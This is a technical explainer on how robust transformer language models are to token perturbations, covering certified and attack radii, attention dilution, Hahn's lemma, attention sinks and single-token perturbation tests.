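# Robustness of transformers to token perturbations: attention dilution, stability margins and preserved utility

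## What is perturbed, and what counts as an unchanged output

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and predicts something about it, most often which token comes next. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. Users misspell words, paraphrase and paste in stray text, and attackers deliberately choose words that change the output. A transformer's robustness to token perturbations is the extent to which its output stays the same under changes like these. Much of the older research concerns classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative, while newer work also covers models that write whole answers.

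A model's robustness is defined only relative to what may change in the input, how large the change may be, and which part of the output must stay the same. The same model can be robust under one set of these choices and not under another.

### From text to the next token

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has one row in a large table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the rest of the network as a residual stream: each position has one running vector, which starts out as the embedding, and every component adds its own contribution to it. In the notation of *Topological Steering* (2026), which also adds position information to the embedding at the start, one layer (or block)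 updates the vector $h_t$ at position $t$ in two steps:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_{1:T})\big)_t, \qquad h_t^{\text{new}} = \tilde h_t + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\tilde h_t)\big).$$

LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. MLP is a small feed-forward network that handles each position separately. Only attention carries information between positions, so if changing the third token of a prompt alters the prediction after the twentieth, the change travelled through attention.

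Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 blocks of 12 heads, and its vectors have 768 entries. The following is a lightly simplified version of the head in Ataei (2026), *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. Three learned matrices turn the normalized vector at each position $j$ into a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. At position $i$ the head then computes

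$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key (64 in GPT-2 small) and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result back to the residual stream. The middle formula is the softmax. It turns the scores $s_{ij}$ into attention weights $a_{ij}$, positive shares that add up to 1. The sums stop at $i$ because in a text-generating model a position can only look backwards.

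Changing token $j$ therefore has two effects on a later position. It replaces the value vector $v_j$, and it shifts the score $s_{ij}$, which moves every other weight too. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raise the third score to 2 and the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, so the first token loses more than a third of its weight although nobody touched it. (Inserting extra tokens also shrinks the existing weights, an effect known as attention dilution.)

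After the last block, as *VISIT* (2023) describes it for GPT-2-style models, the vector at the final position goes through one more normalization and then a decoding matrix, which yields one number per vocabulary entry. These numbers are the logits, and a softmax over them gives the probabilities of the next token. Greedy decoding skips the lottery and takes the token with the highest logit,

$$y_t = \arg\max_v z_t(v),$$

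appends it to the input, and repeats. A classifier works the same way except that it has one logit per class and stops after one decision. Readers who want every detail can find essentially complete pseudocode, about 50 lines of it, in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022).

Greedy decoding matters for robustness tests because random sampling can change the output even when the prompt stays the same, but greedy decoding doesn't remove all noise. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same prompts through the same models in two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, and between 49% and 100% of the generated texts differed, depending on model and benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that for one 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, over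 90% of greedy outputs diverged across system configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. If the perturbed prompt and the baseline are run on different machines, a difference between their outputs may therefore come from rounding error. Repeating the unperturbed prompt under the exact test conditions shows how large this effect is.

### Changing tokens and moving embeddings

A token perturbation replaces, inserts, deletes or reorders tokens. The number of possible perturbations is finite but quickly becomes unmanageable. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) give each changeable position a list of acceptable words, including the original, so the number of possible texts is the product of the list lengths. Ten positions with eight words each make more than a billion texts.

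An embedding perturbation instead adds a small vector to a token's embedding. The result usually matches no token, so no user could type it. Researchers study it anyway because embeddings lie in a continuous space, where derivatives exist and one proof can cover infinitely many inputs. A guarantee for every vector within some distance of an embedding also covers every real token whose embedding lies within that distance. *Text-CRS* (2023) uses this connection for synonyms, since a synonym swap changes embeddings but not word order. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle this way because they change the length of the sequence and shift everything after them.

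There may also be no real token within the guaranteed distance. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) uses a simple check for this, comparing the guarantee's radius with the embedding distances between words and their misspellings, synonyms and antonyms. In its main example, the radius was much smaller than the average distance between a word and its misspelling. The paper used a toy model with a different architecture, but the same check applies directly to transformers, and a certified radius is hard to interpret without it.

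How the perturbation is chosen matters just as much. Random changes represent ordinary noise, while worst-case changes represent an adversary who can search for a harmful input. Yang and colleagues tested both on Google's BERT transformer, using film reviews. An attack succeeded on more than 89.7% of reviews by replacing 4.5 words on average. Yet in more than 90.66% of the neighbourhoods around the reviews, a random substitution left the label unchanged with probability above 0.9. Both results can hold for the same model because harmful texts are widespread but make up a small share of the texts in these neighbourhoods.

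Random testing can easily miss that share. By the sampling formula of Yang and colleagues, about 1,060 random texts are enough to estimate the share of harmless changes to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. If one text in a thousand flips the label, a sample of this size contains no flips about a third of the time. The billion texts from the earlier example would still contain about a million flips, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

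### Norms and budgets

A norm measures the size of a perturbation vector as a single number. For example, suppose an embedding with two entries moves by $\delta = (0.3, -0.4)$. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. The maximum norm is the largest absolute entry, $\|\delta\|_\infty = 0.4$. Some papers use the sum of absolute entries, $\|\delta\|_1 = 0.7$. For word swaps, the natural size is the number of words replaced.

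A perturbation radius means little unless its norm is stated, because norms that nearly agree for a vector with two entries can differ widely for one with hundreds. In 768 dimensions, a vector with maximum norm $r$ can have a Euclidean length of up to $\sqrt{768}\,r \approx 27.7\,r$. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for the nearest single-word replacement that flips a sentiment classifier. For a one-layer model on Yelp reviews, the average distance was 13.9 in the sum norm, 1.0 in the Euclidean norm and 0.155 in the maximum norm.

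It also matters whether the budget, meaning the largest size allowed, applies to each token or to the whole sequence. Shi and colleagues give each perturbed position its own budget and hold the other tokens fixed. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) measures the whole sequence at once, using the square root of the summed squared lengths of all the token changes. If 16 tokens each move by 0.1, the per-token size is 0.1 and the whole-sequence size is $\sqrt{16} \times 0.1 = 0.4$. A whole-sequence budget of 0.4 would also allow one token to move by 0.4 while the rest stay fixed, but a per-token budget of 0.1 would not. The guaranteed radius also depends on how many positions are perturbed. For the same kind of one-layer Yelp model, the average Euclidean radius that Shi and colleagues could guarantee fell from 0.483 with one perturbed position to 0.290 with two, even though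 the second test used shorter sentences.

### Which part of the output has to stay the same

At least four things could count as "the output": the next token, the full text, the probability distribution over next tokens, and the final answer a reader takes from the text. Even on a short prompt, a perturbation can change one of these and leave another unchanged. Suppose a model is asked "What is 6 times 7?" and its first token is "The" with probability 0.60, "42" with probability 0.30, and something else with probability 0.10. Greedy decoding produces "The answer is 42." The table shows made-up outputs for three changed versions of this prompt.

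| Changed prompt | First-token probabilities ("The" / "42") | Greedy text | Next token | Distribution | Full text | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What's 6 times 7? | 0.50 / 0.40 | The answer is 42. | same | changed | same | same |
| Hi, what is 6 times 7? | 0.40 / 0.50 | 42. | changed | changed | changed | same |
| What is 6 tims 7? | 0.60 / 0.30 | The answer is 13. | same | same | changed | changed |

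A test that checks only the first token, or even its entire distribution, misses the damage in the third row because it appears later in the text.

Two standard measures of a change in distribution are total variation and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $p$ before and $q$ after the change,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

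Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved, 0.10 in the first row and 0.20 in the second. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the probability gap between the two leading tokens. In the example the gap is 0.30, so a flip needs a total variation of at least 0.15, which only the second row reaches. The paper studies changes to a model's weights, but the proof holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to changed prompts. The converse does not hold, because a large shift among unlikely tokens can leave the top token unchanged.

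The measured rate of unchanged outputs depends heavily on which of these criteria is used. In the number-format experiments of Du and colleagues, a 1.1-billion-parameter model produced identical text for 41% of school mathematics problems but the same final number for 58%. On programming tasks with a larger model, only 26.2% of the token sequences matched, but the pass-or-fail test result was the same in 97.6% of cases. These experiments perturbed rounding rather than tokens, so the rates won't transfer, but outputs can differ in the same ways whatever caused the change.

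Average accuracy is the least sensitive measure, since gains and losses cancel. One model tested by Du and colleagues scored 27% in one format and 28% in the other, yet 19 of its 100 answers had switched between right and wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed counting these switches, which it calls "flips", when comparing a compressed model with the original. (Felicio uses the same word for a changed top token, so the term needs checking in each paper.) Counting changed tokens doesn't measure how the changes affect accuracy. Felicio deleted weights from one model in two ways that changed tokens at nearly the same rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

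### The Lipschitz constant

To connect the size of an input change to the size of an output change, most guarantees use a Lipschitz constant: the largest factor by which a function can stretch a distance. For a function $f$ on a set $\mathcal X$ of inputs, it is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_{|\mathcal X}) = \sup_{X \ne Y \in \mathcal X} \frac{\|f(X) - f(Y)\|}{\|X - Y\|}.$$

If the Lipschitz constant is 3 and the input moves by at most 0.1 within the set, the output moves by at most 0.3. The local Lipschitz constant at a single input is the size of the derivative there.

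A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the set of inputs considered. For $f(x) = x^2$, the constant on the interval from $-R$ to $R$ is $2R$, so no finite constant works for all numbers. Self-attention has the same problem, as Castin and colleagues recount from earlier work. In practice, normalization avoids it by keeping the vectors entering attention inside a ball of fixed radius. Relying on a local constant is also risky. At $x = 0$ the derivative of $x^2$ is zero, yet a step of 1 changes the output by 1. A guarantee for a step of a given size therefore needs a constant that holds over the whole region the step can reach.

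### Bracketing the distance to the nearest flip

Once the kind of perturbation, the norm, the budget and the meaning of "unchanged" are all fixed, every input has some true distance $r^*$ to the nearest change that alters the output. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so an assessor closes in on it from both sides:

$$r_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; r^* \;\le\; r_{\text{attack}}.$$

The certified radius is the distance within which a proof rules out any perturbation that flips the decision, while the attack radius is the distance to a perturbation that has been found to flip it. A failed attack doesn't show that the decision is stable, because the search may have been poor, and a failed proof doesn't show that the decision can be flipped, because the bounds may have been too crude. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction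 Refinement*, call a proof failure caused by crude bounds a false alarm.

Shi and colleagues report both ends for their Yelp classifiers. These are average Euclidean radii for one perturbed position, over ten test sentences:

| Layers | Certified radius | Nearest flipping word | Certified as share of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

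As depth increases, the certified radius falls almost sevenfold, while the distance to the nearest word that flips the decision barely changes. This is probably because the proof method gets looser with each layer, not because deeper models are more fragile, but the table can't settle the question. The attack column comes from trying every word in the vocabulary, so it is exact for single-word swaps. The certificate covers all vectors in the ball, including those that match no word, and one of those might flip the decision at a much smaller distance. With a cruder proof method, the certified radius for the same three-layer model was $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$, less than a billionth of the distance to the nearest flipping word. That guarantee is valid but gives almost no information about the model.

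Better proofs can tighten the bounds on a model's robustness without changing the model. On the same six-layer classifiers, Liu and colleagues certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from Shi and colleagues' method, so at least that much of the apparent fragility in those cases came from the looseness of the older method. Ataei objects more generally that existing verifiers for attention don't guarantee how loose their bounds are, so a small certified radius could reflect either a loose bound or a fragile model.

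Robustness to word swaps can sometimes be determined exactly by testing every possible swap. A 30-word text with seven alternatives per word has 210 single swaps and 21,315 double swaps, few enough for a computer to run them all. The number grows quickly, however, reaching about 1.4 million for triple swaps.

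## Estimating a token's influence from attention

Testing every swap is practical only for short texts. A 4,000-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 200 million single swaps, so an assessor has to guess which tokens are worth testing. Attention weights are a natural starting point, because the model already computes them and a changed token can affect later positions only through attention. A token's influence also depends on its value vector, on how much the swap changes its weight, and on how many layers follow, so a weight of 0.001 suggests very little influence but does not guarantee it.

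### How weights shrink with length

Suppose a position attends to $n$ tokens. One of them has a score of $s + D$ and the other $n-1$ all have the score $s$. The softmax then gives the favoured token a weight of

$$a = \frac{e^{s+D}}{e^{s+D} + (n-1)e^{s}} = \frac{e^D}{e^D + n - 1}.$$

The common score cancels, so only the advantage $D$ and the number of competitors matter.

| Score advantage $D$ | Weight among 1,000 tokens | Weight among 100,000 tokens |
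|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.15% |
| 6.9 | 50% | 1% |
| 11.5 | 99% | 50% |

An advantage of 5 gives the favoured token about 148 times the weight of any single competitor. Its share of the total weight is 13% against 999 competitors, but about 0.15% against 99,999. This drop is the simplest form of attention dilution. A token needs an advantage of $\ln(n-1)$ to receive half the weight, which grows slowly but without limit as $n$ increases.

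*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) measured the spread of attention scores, the highest minus the lowest, in each head of two Gemma models given a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average spread was 5.69 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 in the 7-billion-parameter model. A token's lead over the others, $D$, can't exceed the spread, so substituting the spread for $D$ gives a ceiling on every attention weight in the head. For a spread of 5.69 and 4,000 tokens, the ceiling is about 7%.

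The spread varies a lot around these averages, though. The largest for a single head was 14.78 in the smaller model and 32.74 in the larger one. If these spreads stayed the same in longer inputs, the smaller model's head could keep half its weight on one token in inputs of up to about 2.6 million tokens, and the larger model's head in inputs of more than 100 trillion, so length alone wouldn't dilute the attention of heads like these in any realistic prompt.

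Veličković and colleagues prove that dilution is unavoidable in transformers with a finite vocabulary as the input grows. A finite vocabulary has a finite set of embeddings. Attention only takes averages and the feedforward parts are continuous, so the vectors in later layers stay within fixed limits, and so do the scores. If the spread of the scores is at most $S$, each of the $n$ attention weights lies between $e^{-S}/n$ and $e^{S}/n$. The proof requires heads that attend to the whole input, because a head with a sliding window of 100 tokens never has more than 100 candidates, however long the text is.

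An assessor can also get a ceiling on the spread from the model's weights, without choosing a test input. With the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, it is

$$S \le \frac{2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|x_q\|\,\max_j\|x_j\|}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices stretch a vector, and the $x$'s are the vectors that enter the head. Layer normalization keeps the lengths of these vectors in check, so the two matrices largely decide how sharply a head can focus.

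Dilution reduces the influence of every token, including the one that should decide the answer, so it isn't purely good for robustness. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening the softmax at test time, by an amount that depended on how spread out the weights were, raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists the same effect, under the name "softmax crowding", among the reasons models use much less context than they nominally accept.

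### From a weight to a change in the head's output

Split the tokens into a kept group $K$ and a removed group $R$, and let $m$ be the total weight of the removed tokens. Write $\bar v_K$ and $\bar v_R$ for the weighted averages of the value vectors within each group. Before the output matrix $W_O$, the head produces

$$y = (1-m)\,\bar v_K + m\,\bar v_R.$$

Now hide the removed tokens from the head. The scores of the kept tokens haven't changed, so their weights keep the same proportions and simply grow until they add up to 1. The new output is $y' = \bar v_K$, and subtracting gives the omitted-mass identity:

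$$y' - y = m\,(\bar v_K - \bar v_R).$$

For example, if the values are single numbers with a kept average of 2, a removed average of $-3$ and a removed weight of 0.1, the output is $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.5$ before the removal and 2 after it. The shift of 0.5 is the removed weight, 0.1, times the difference between the two averages, 5.

This is an equation rather than a bound, and it shows that weight is only half of the estimate. Tokens with a lot of weight can be removed for free if their values happen to match the average of the rest. If no value vector is longer than $V$, the shift is at most $2mV$. For a single token $j$ the identity also has a more convenient form,

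$$y' - y = \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}\,(y - v_j),$$

which contains only quantities from the original run. An assessor can therefore compute the effect of hiding each token in turn without rerunning the model at all.

The result is exact only for one head with everything else held fixed. Deleting a token from the prompt also shifts the later tokens one position earlier. From the second layer on, the remaining tokens' vectors already contain some information from the deleted token, and masking it at that point doesn't remove that information.

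Replacing a token is harder to predict than removing it. If $r$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values, then swapping token $j$ changes the output by

$$y' - y = a'_j\,(v'_j - r) - a_j\,(v_j - r),$$

where the primes mark the weight and value of the new token. The original run gives $a_j$ but not $a'_j$. A low weight shows that the present token contributes little. It doesn't show that every possible replacement would.

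The same algebra covers insertions. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, need it because their theory compares prompts of different lengths, which they make equal with padding tokens. In their padding lemma, $m$ stands for the number of added tokens and no longer for a weight:

$$\|y'-y\| \;\le\; 2C_V\,\frac{Z_{\text{pad}}}{Z_{\text{orig}}+Z_{\text{pad}}} \;\le\; 2C_V\, m\, e^{-\Delta}.$$

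Here $Z_{\text{orig}}$ and $Z_{\text{pad}}$ are the sums of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the original and the added tokens, $C_V$ is the length of the longest value vector, and $\Delta$ is the gap between a high-scoring original token and the highest-scoring added one. The fraction in the middle is the share of weight that the padding takes, so the first inequality follows from applying the omitted-mass identity to tokens that are added rather than removed. With $C_V = 1$, the lemma guarantees that the shift is at most 0.1 for up to 7 added tokens when the gap is 5, and for up to 1,159 when the gap is 10.

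Tong and colleagues assume that padding tokens have an embedding of zero, but their proof uses only scores and value lengths. It therefore works for any inserted text, as long as the original tokens enter the head unchanged. This is true in the first layer if those tokens keep the same position information, but generally not in later layers.

A shift in a head's output also doesn't necessarily change the model's decision. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) analyzes this for a one-layer model whose prompt fills up with irrelevant text. The $r$ relevant tokens all have the same attention score, and every irrelevant token's score is lower by $\Delta$. As in the omitted-mass identity, the change in the logits is the irrelevant tokens' share of the attention weight times a difference of averages, passed through a fixed matrix. When $r = 50$ and $\Delta = 3$, about 1,000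 irrelevant tokens are enough to receive half the weight.

To get from there to errors, they assume that each irrelevant token pushes the gap between the right answer and its rival in a random direction, with an average of zero. If the error rate is $\varepsilon$ without irrelevant text, then with $N$ irrelevant tokens it becomes

$$\varepsilon_N = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{1 + N/(r e^{2\Delta})}}\right),$$

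where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Start from an error rate of 1%. The 1,000 tokens that take half the weight raise it only to about 1.2%. With 100,000 irrelevant tokens, which hold 99% of the weight, it is 17%. Random pushes mostly cancel, and dilution shrinks the winning answer's lead without reversing it. An attacker would of course choose tokens that all push the same way, and then the formula no longer applies.

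### Hahn's limit on a single changed symbol

The calculations so far cover one head. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, extends the argument to a whole transformer. According to Lemma 5, exchanging one input symbol other than the last changes the final activation at the last position by $O(1/n)$, where $n$ is the input length and the constant depends on the model but not on $n$.

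Suppose the token at position $i$ is replaced, changing its embedding by $\delta$, and each layer has $H$ heads.

1. The activations have bounded length, so all attention scores lie between $-A$ and $A$. The largest possible weight arises when one token scores $A$ and all others $-A$. This is the earlier formula with $D = 2A$, and it gives a weight of at most $e^{2A}/(n-1)$.
2. At the input, position $i$ has moved by $\|\delta\|$ and no other position has moved.
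3. In the first layer, every other position receives the change at $i$ multiplied by a weight of order $1/n$. Position $i$ keeps its own large change through the residual connection.
4. In each later layer, the other positions receive the large change at $i$, again with a weight of order $1/n$, plus a weighted average of changes that are already of order $1/n$. The total is still of order $1/n$. The feedforward part stretches it by at most its Lipschitz constant $L_f$.
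5. After $k$ layers, every position except $i$ has moved by at most $H^k C^{2k}\|\delta\|/n$, with $C = 2(1 + e^{2A} + L_f)$. The model reads its answer from the last position, which isn't $i$, so the bound applies there.

Steps 3 and 4 of the written proof compare two averages as if they had the same weights, but the exchange also changes the weights. This gap can be repaired because the change in weights only adds another term of order $1/n$. Position $i$ has a weight of order $1/n$ before and after the exchange, and the scores among the other tokens change only by order $1/n$. The extra term increases the constant but does not change the rate.

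Hahn assumes a fixed number of layers, bounded scores and a feedforward part with a finite Lipschitz constant. Hahn also assumes that every position attends to the whole input, which isn't true of text generators. In a text generator, the second position attends to only two tokens, so changing the first can affect it strongly. In general, position $j$ dilutes a change by a factor of $j$ rather than the input length $n$. Adding up these contributions gives one factor of $\log n$ for each layer after the first, so the bound for $L$ layers becomes $(\log n)^{L-1}/n$, which still goes to zero as $n$ grows, but more slowly.

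### When scores grow with length

Hahn used the lemma to argue that transformers can't handle tasks in which every symbol matters. The standard example is parity, or whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the right answer but barely changes the final activation when the string is long, so the model's predicted probabilities for the two answers converge as the string gets longer.

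Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, replied by building a transformer by hand that gets parity right for strings of any length. For even $n$ its output logit is $\pm 2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ is a constant of their choice and the sign gives the answer. At $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$, the model gives an odd string a probability of 0.5000004 of being odd, and an even string 0.4999996. This agrees with the lemma, since the activation hardly moves. Yet every single-bit change flips the decision. A bound on how far the output moves is no protection when the margin is smaller still. (Chiang and Cholak never managed to train a transformer to do this, so trained models are unlikely to be this extreme.)

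Their second example is the simpler task of deciding whether a string starts with a 1. One hand-built version gives the first bit a score advantage of $c$, but the other bits also affect the output. It can fail when $c \le \log(n-1)$. With $c = 5$ and 1,000 positions, the first bit has 13% of the weight, and the model misreads a string that starts with 1 if it contains 426 or fewer 1s. In random strings this happens about twice in a million. An attacker who starts from such a string with 500 1s can cause the error by changing 74 of the other bits. Dilution makes each of these bits harmless alone, but it also lowers the first bit's weight enough that changing many of them together can reverse the output.

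Chiang and Cholak's remedy is to multiply all attention scores by $\log n$. An advantage of 1 then becomes an advantage of $\log n$, and the favoured token's weight is

$$\frac{e^{\log n}}{e^{\log n} + n - 1} = \frac{n}{2n-1},$$

slightly more than one half at any length. Hahn's lemma no longer applies because the scores aren't bounded any more. The change helped trained models too. Standard transformers that had learned the first-bit task on strings of around 10 symbols were hardly better than chance at length 1,000, whereas those with scaled scores reached perfect accuracy from every training length. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths. When the model trained on short sentences and translated long ones, its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, rose from 11.4 to 12.4.

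This can both help and harm robustness, because a token that keeps half the weight at any length can also do damage at any length. An assessor should therefore check whether the model scales its attention scores with length before relying on the $1/n$ rate.

Layer normalization is another way around the lemma. It divides a vector by its standard deviation, so it can enlarge a tiny difference to full size, and no finite Lipschitz constant exists. Real implementations prevent division by zero by adding a small number, commonly $10^{-5}$, under the square root. With that value, normalization can enlarge a change by a factor of at most about 316. Chiang and Cholak accept that the lemma then holds again, though with a much larger constant.

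### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention weight on a token with hardly any content, usually the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that these attention sinks limit how much the tokens mix. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, and too much blending makes all positions look alike. In one head of Gemma 7B that they examined closely, the marker had the shortest value vector of all the tokens. When such a head puts its weight on the marker, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

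Sinks are very common in large models. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78.29% of the 16,128 heads gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.8. The share was 73.49% in the 70-billion-parameter version and 45.97% in the 8-billion one. The 78.29% is a share of heads, although the paper's introduction describes it as almost 80% of the attention. It implies that the first token received at least $0.7829 \times 0.8$, or about 63%, of the attention on average.

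Attention sinks and longer texts both damp perturbations, but they affect the head's output differently. Suppose 100 ordinary tokens have equal scores, so each gets 1% of the attention weight. If a sink takes 80%, each is left with 0.2%, the same as if the text had grown to 500 tokens. The extra 400 tokens would add their own values to the head's output, but a sink with a short value vector adds almost nothing. Removing that sink would still return each token's weight to 1% and, by the omitted-mass identity, make the output about five times larger.

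Length can also weaken the sink itself, so a sink measured on a short text may not be present in a long one. Barbero and colleagues measured sinks in the Llama models on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. If the other tokens had equal scores, a weight of 0.8 among 64 tokens would correspond to a score advantage of about 5.5. Among 4,000 tokens, the same advantage would give a weight of only about 0.06. Training seems to compensate for this at least in part. In small models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were nearly absent after training on contexts of 128 tokens and much more frequent after training on longer ones.

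To follow a perturbation through several layers, Barbero and colleagues bound how sensitive position $j$ in the last layer is to a small movement of token $i$'s embedding:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar a^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1 i}.$$

Each term of the sum corresponds to a path by which the change can travel from $i$ to $j$, with one position per layer. The factor $\bar a_{jk}$ is the sum of the attention weights that position $j$ places on position $k$ across all heads of a layer, plus a constant for the residual connection if $j = k$. $C$ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any layer.

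In a model with three tokens, two layers of one head each, and a residual constant of 1, a change to the second token can reach the third position by two paths. It can move there in the first layer and stay, or stay at the second position and move in the second layer. If every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the two paths add up to $\tfrac13 \times \tfrac43 + \tfrac32 \times \tfrac13 \approx 0.94$. If the first token is instead a sink that takes 80% of the attention at both later positions, with the rest spread evenly, the sum falls to $0.1 \times 1.1 + 1.2 \times 0.1 = 0.23$, about a quarter of the previous value, and the reduction compounds with more layers.

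The formula helps show where a perturbation can travel, but it isn't a guarantee. Barbero and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed in the derivation, so the formula omits any effect of shifts in the perturbed token's scores. A derivative also covers only very small changes, not word swaps.

They tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing "the greatest writer" to "the best writer" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, which keeps the number of tokens the same. They compared the internal vectors before and after the swap at every position and layer, once with the beginning-of-text marker and once without. Without the marker, the attention patterns became much smoother and the swap disturbed the vectors far more.

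This fits the theory, but the test has a serious confound, because removing the marker takes away the sink and may also break the model. In one of Barbero and colleagues' own small models, which had always seen the marker at the start during training, removing it cut the sink rate (here the share of heads giving the first token an average weight above 0.3) from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model in that state might react strongly to a swapped word for reasons other than the missing sink. Another of their small models, which had the marker at the start of each document but not always at the start of its context, would be a better candidate for the experiment. Removing the marker there lowered the sink rate from 83.33% to 50.24% and barely changed the loss, from 2.67 to 2.68. The Gemma test also used a single pair of prompts and measured internal vectors,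 so it leaves open whether the model's next token would have changed.

### Where the estimate fails

The last token is the clearest exception, and Hahn rightly excludes it. The residual connection carries its vector to the output without weighting it by attention. The last token also supplies the query, so changing it can alter every attention weight at the position where the model makes its prediction. Its own attention weight captures neither effect, so an assessor should test the last token directly, however small that weight is.

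Sharply focused heads are a less obvious problem. *SSA* (2025) describes how the softmax saturates when the gap between scores is large enough, putting nearly all the weight on one token, whether or not that token is relevant to the task. Replacing this token can change the head's output completely, at any input length. Replacing one of the other tokens can also change the output, despite their tiny weights, because the new token can take most of the weight. Suppose one of 1,000 tokens scores 12 above the rest, so that it holds 99.4% of the weight and each of the others holds about 0.0006%. If one of those others is replaced with a token that scores 14 above the remaining 998, the new token gets 88%.

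The Gemma 7B head with the short marker value behaves much like this. It attends to the sink by default, but focuses sharply on an apostrophe when the previous token is one. In a text without apostrophes, an assessor can't tell from the head's weights what inserting one would do. An assessor can detect this problem by recording which token gets the largest weight in each head before and after a few trial changes. If that token changes, the weights from the original run are a poor guide to that head.

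Large value vectors also distort the ranking. A token with a weight of 0.01 and a value vector of length 50 adds as much to the output as one with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 1. In the apostrophe head, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so sorting by weight alone would overrate the marker's contribution. The single-token form of the omitted-mass identity takes the values into account and requires hardly more computation.

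Depth weakens the theoretical bounds the most. The constant in Hahn's lemma grows as $H^k C^{2k}$ with the number of layers $k$. If the scores lie between $-3$ and 3, a range close to the Gemma averages, $C$ is above 800. For a model with the 12 layers and 12 heads of GPT-2 small, the multiplier exceeds $10^{82}$, so the input would need more than $10^{82}$ tokens before the bound fell below the size of the original embedding change. The $1/n$ rate describes how influence fades in a fixed model as its input grows, but it can't certify that a particular prompt is robust, and searches have found single tokens that flip the decisions of small models. Attention weights are still useful for choosing which tokens to test first, although direct tests show that a token's share of attention isn't enough to tell whether the decision depends on it.

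## Testing which tokens matter by changing them

The direct way to test whether a token matters is to change it, run the model again and compare the outputs. This requires no assumptions about attention heads or layers, and a 1,000-token prompt needs only 1,000 extra runs if each token is changed once. Interpreting the results is harder, because every way of changing a token also changes something else about the input. Also, if either of two tokens is enough to support the answer, changing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

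### The basic procedure

The assessor fixes the prompt, the model, the number format, the hardware and greedy decoding, and repeats the unchanged prompt to measure rounding noise. If $w$ is the winning token on the original prompt, its lead over the strongest rival on a changed prompt $x'$ is

$$m(x') = z_w(x') - \max_{v \ne w} z_v(x').$$

Here $w$ is the model's top choice on the original prompt, and $m$ is the score of $w$ minus the highest score among the other options. On the original prompt, $m$ is therefore the gap between the top two scores. Because $w$ stays fixed, $m$ turns negative when the decision flips. The assessor changes one token, records $m$ and whether the decision flipped, and restores the token before changing the next.

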